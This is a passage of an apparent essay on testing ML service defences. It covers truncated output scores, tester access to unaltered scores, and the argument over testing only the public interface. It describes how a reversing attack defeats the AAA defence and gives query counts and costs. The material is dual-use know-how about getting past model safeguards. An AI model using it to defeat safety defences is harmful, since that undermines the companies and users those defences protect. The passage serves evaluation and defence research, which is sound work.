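Truncated scores cause a different problem for tests of language models. Suppose a service shows the 20 most likely tokens and the last of them has a probability of 0.0004. The tester then knows only that a missing token's probability is between zero and 0.0004. An update could make a dangerous token a hundred times more likely, raising its probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and the tester would see no change.

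The best solution is to give testers both the public interface, which alters the scores, and a clean one, which doesn't. They need the public one because most attackers face it, and the clean one to find out why an attack failed. Running the same pictures through both would also let them measure the distortion instead of inferring it from thousands of replies. A company's help matters even when outsiders do well without it. Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of OpenAI's models themselves, for example, but needed OpenAI to confirm them.

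Companies have a reason to refuse to give testers unaltered scores, since these also make a model easier to copy. They could limit the number of queries and require testers to keep the replies confidential. Or they could run the testers' programs on their own machines and release only the results, though the testers would then have to trust that the scores were unaltered. If the alteration follows a fixed formula, the testers can check by applying it to a sample of the supposedly unaltered scores and comparing the results with what the public interface returns for the same inputs.

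### The case for testing only the public interface

Chen and colleagues argue that a defence like AAA shouldn't be judged by what an all-knowing attacker could do. In practice, they say, attackers see only the service's output and don't know which defence it uses. Finding out takes extra queries, and designing an attack around the defence takes skilled work. On this view, a test that uses the model's weights or unaltered scores measures a situation that most attackers will never be in, and making them send more queries is a real benefit.

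"Adversarial Attack on Attackers", the paper that introduced AAA, doesn't claim that AAA makes the model itself more robust. It warns that AAA would improperly raise a model's result on AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for comparing models, so it too supports using separate tests.

Their argument is weaker on what attackers need to know. The reversing attack that broke AAA doesn't use the defence's formula or settings, and anyone whose search gets stuck might think of it. Once someone publishes such an attack, others can run it without skilled work. Keeping the details secret may still delay attackers, but a company can't learn how long the delay will last from a test that assumes secrecy.

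A defence that forces an attacker to send more queries to a service can be useful, because the company can count the queries, charge for them and refuse them. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence isn't more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one, which is right for an attacker who has the weights and can run the attack unobserved. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, the reversing attack on AAA took nearly 3,000 queries per success, about 25 times as many as the ordinary attack on the undefended model. A service that blocks accounts after 1,000 near-identical pictures could stop many attacks of that length. Without such a limit, AAA would add about 28 cents to the cost of each success at Amazon's 2016 price.
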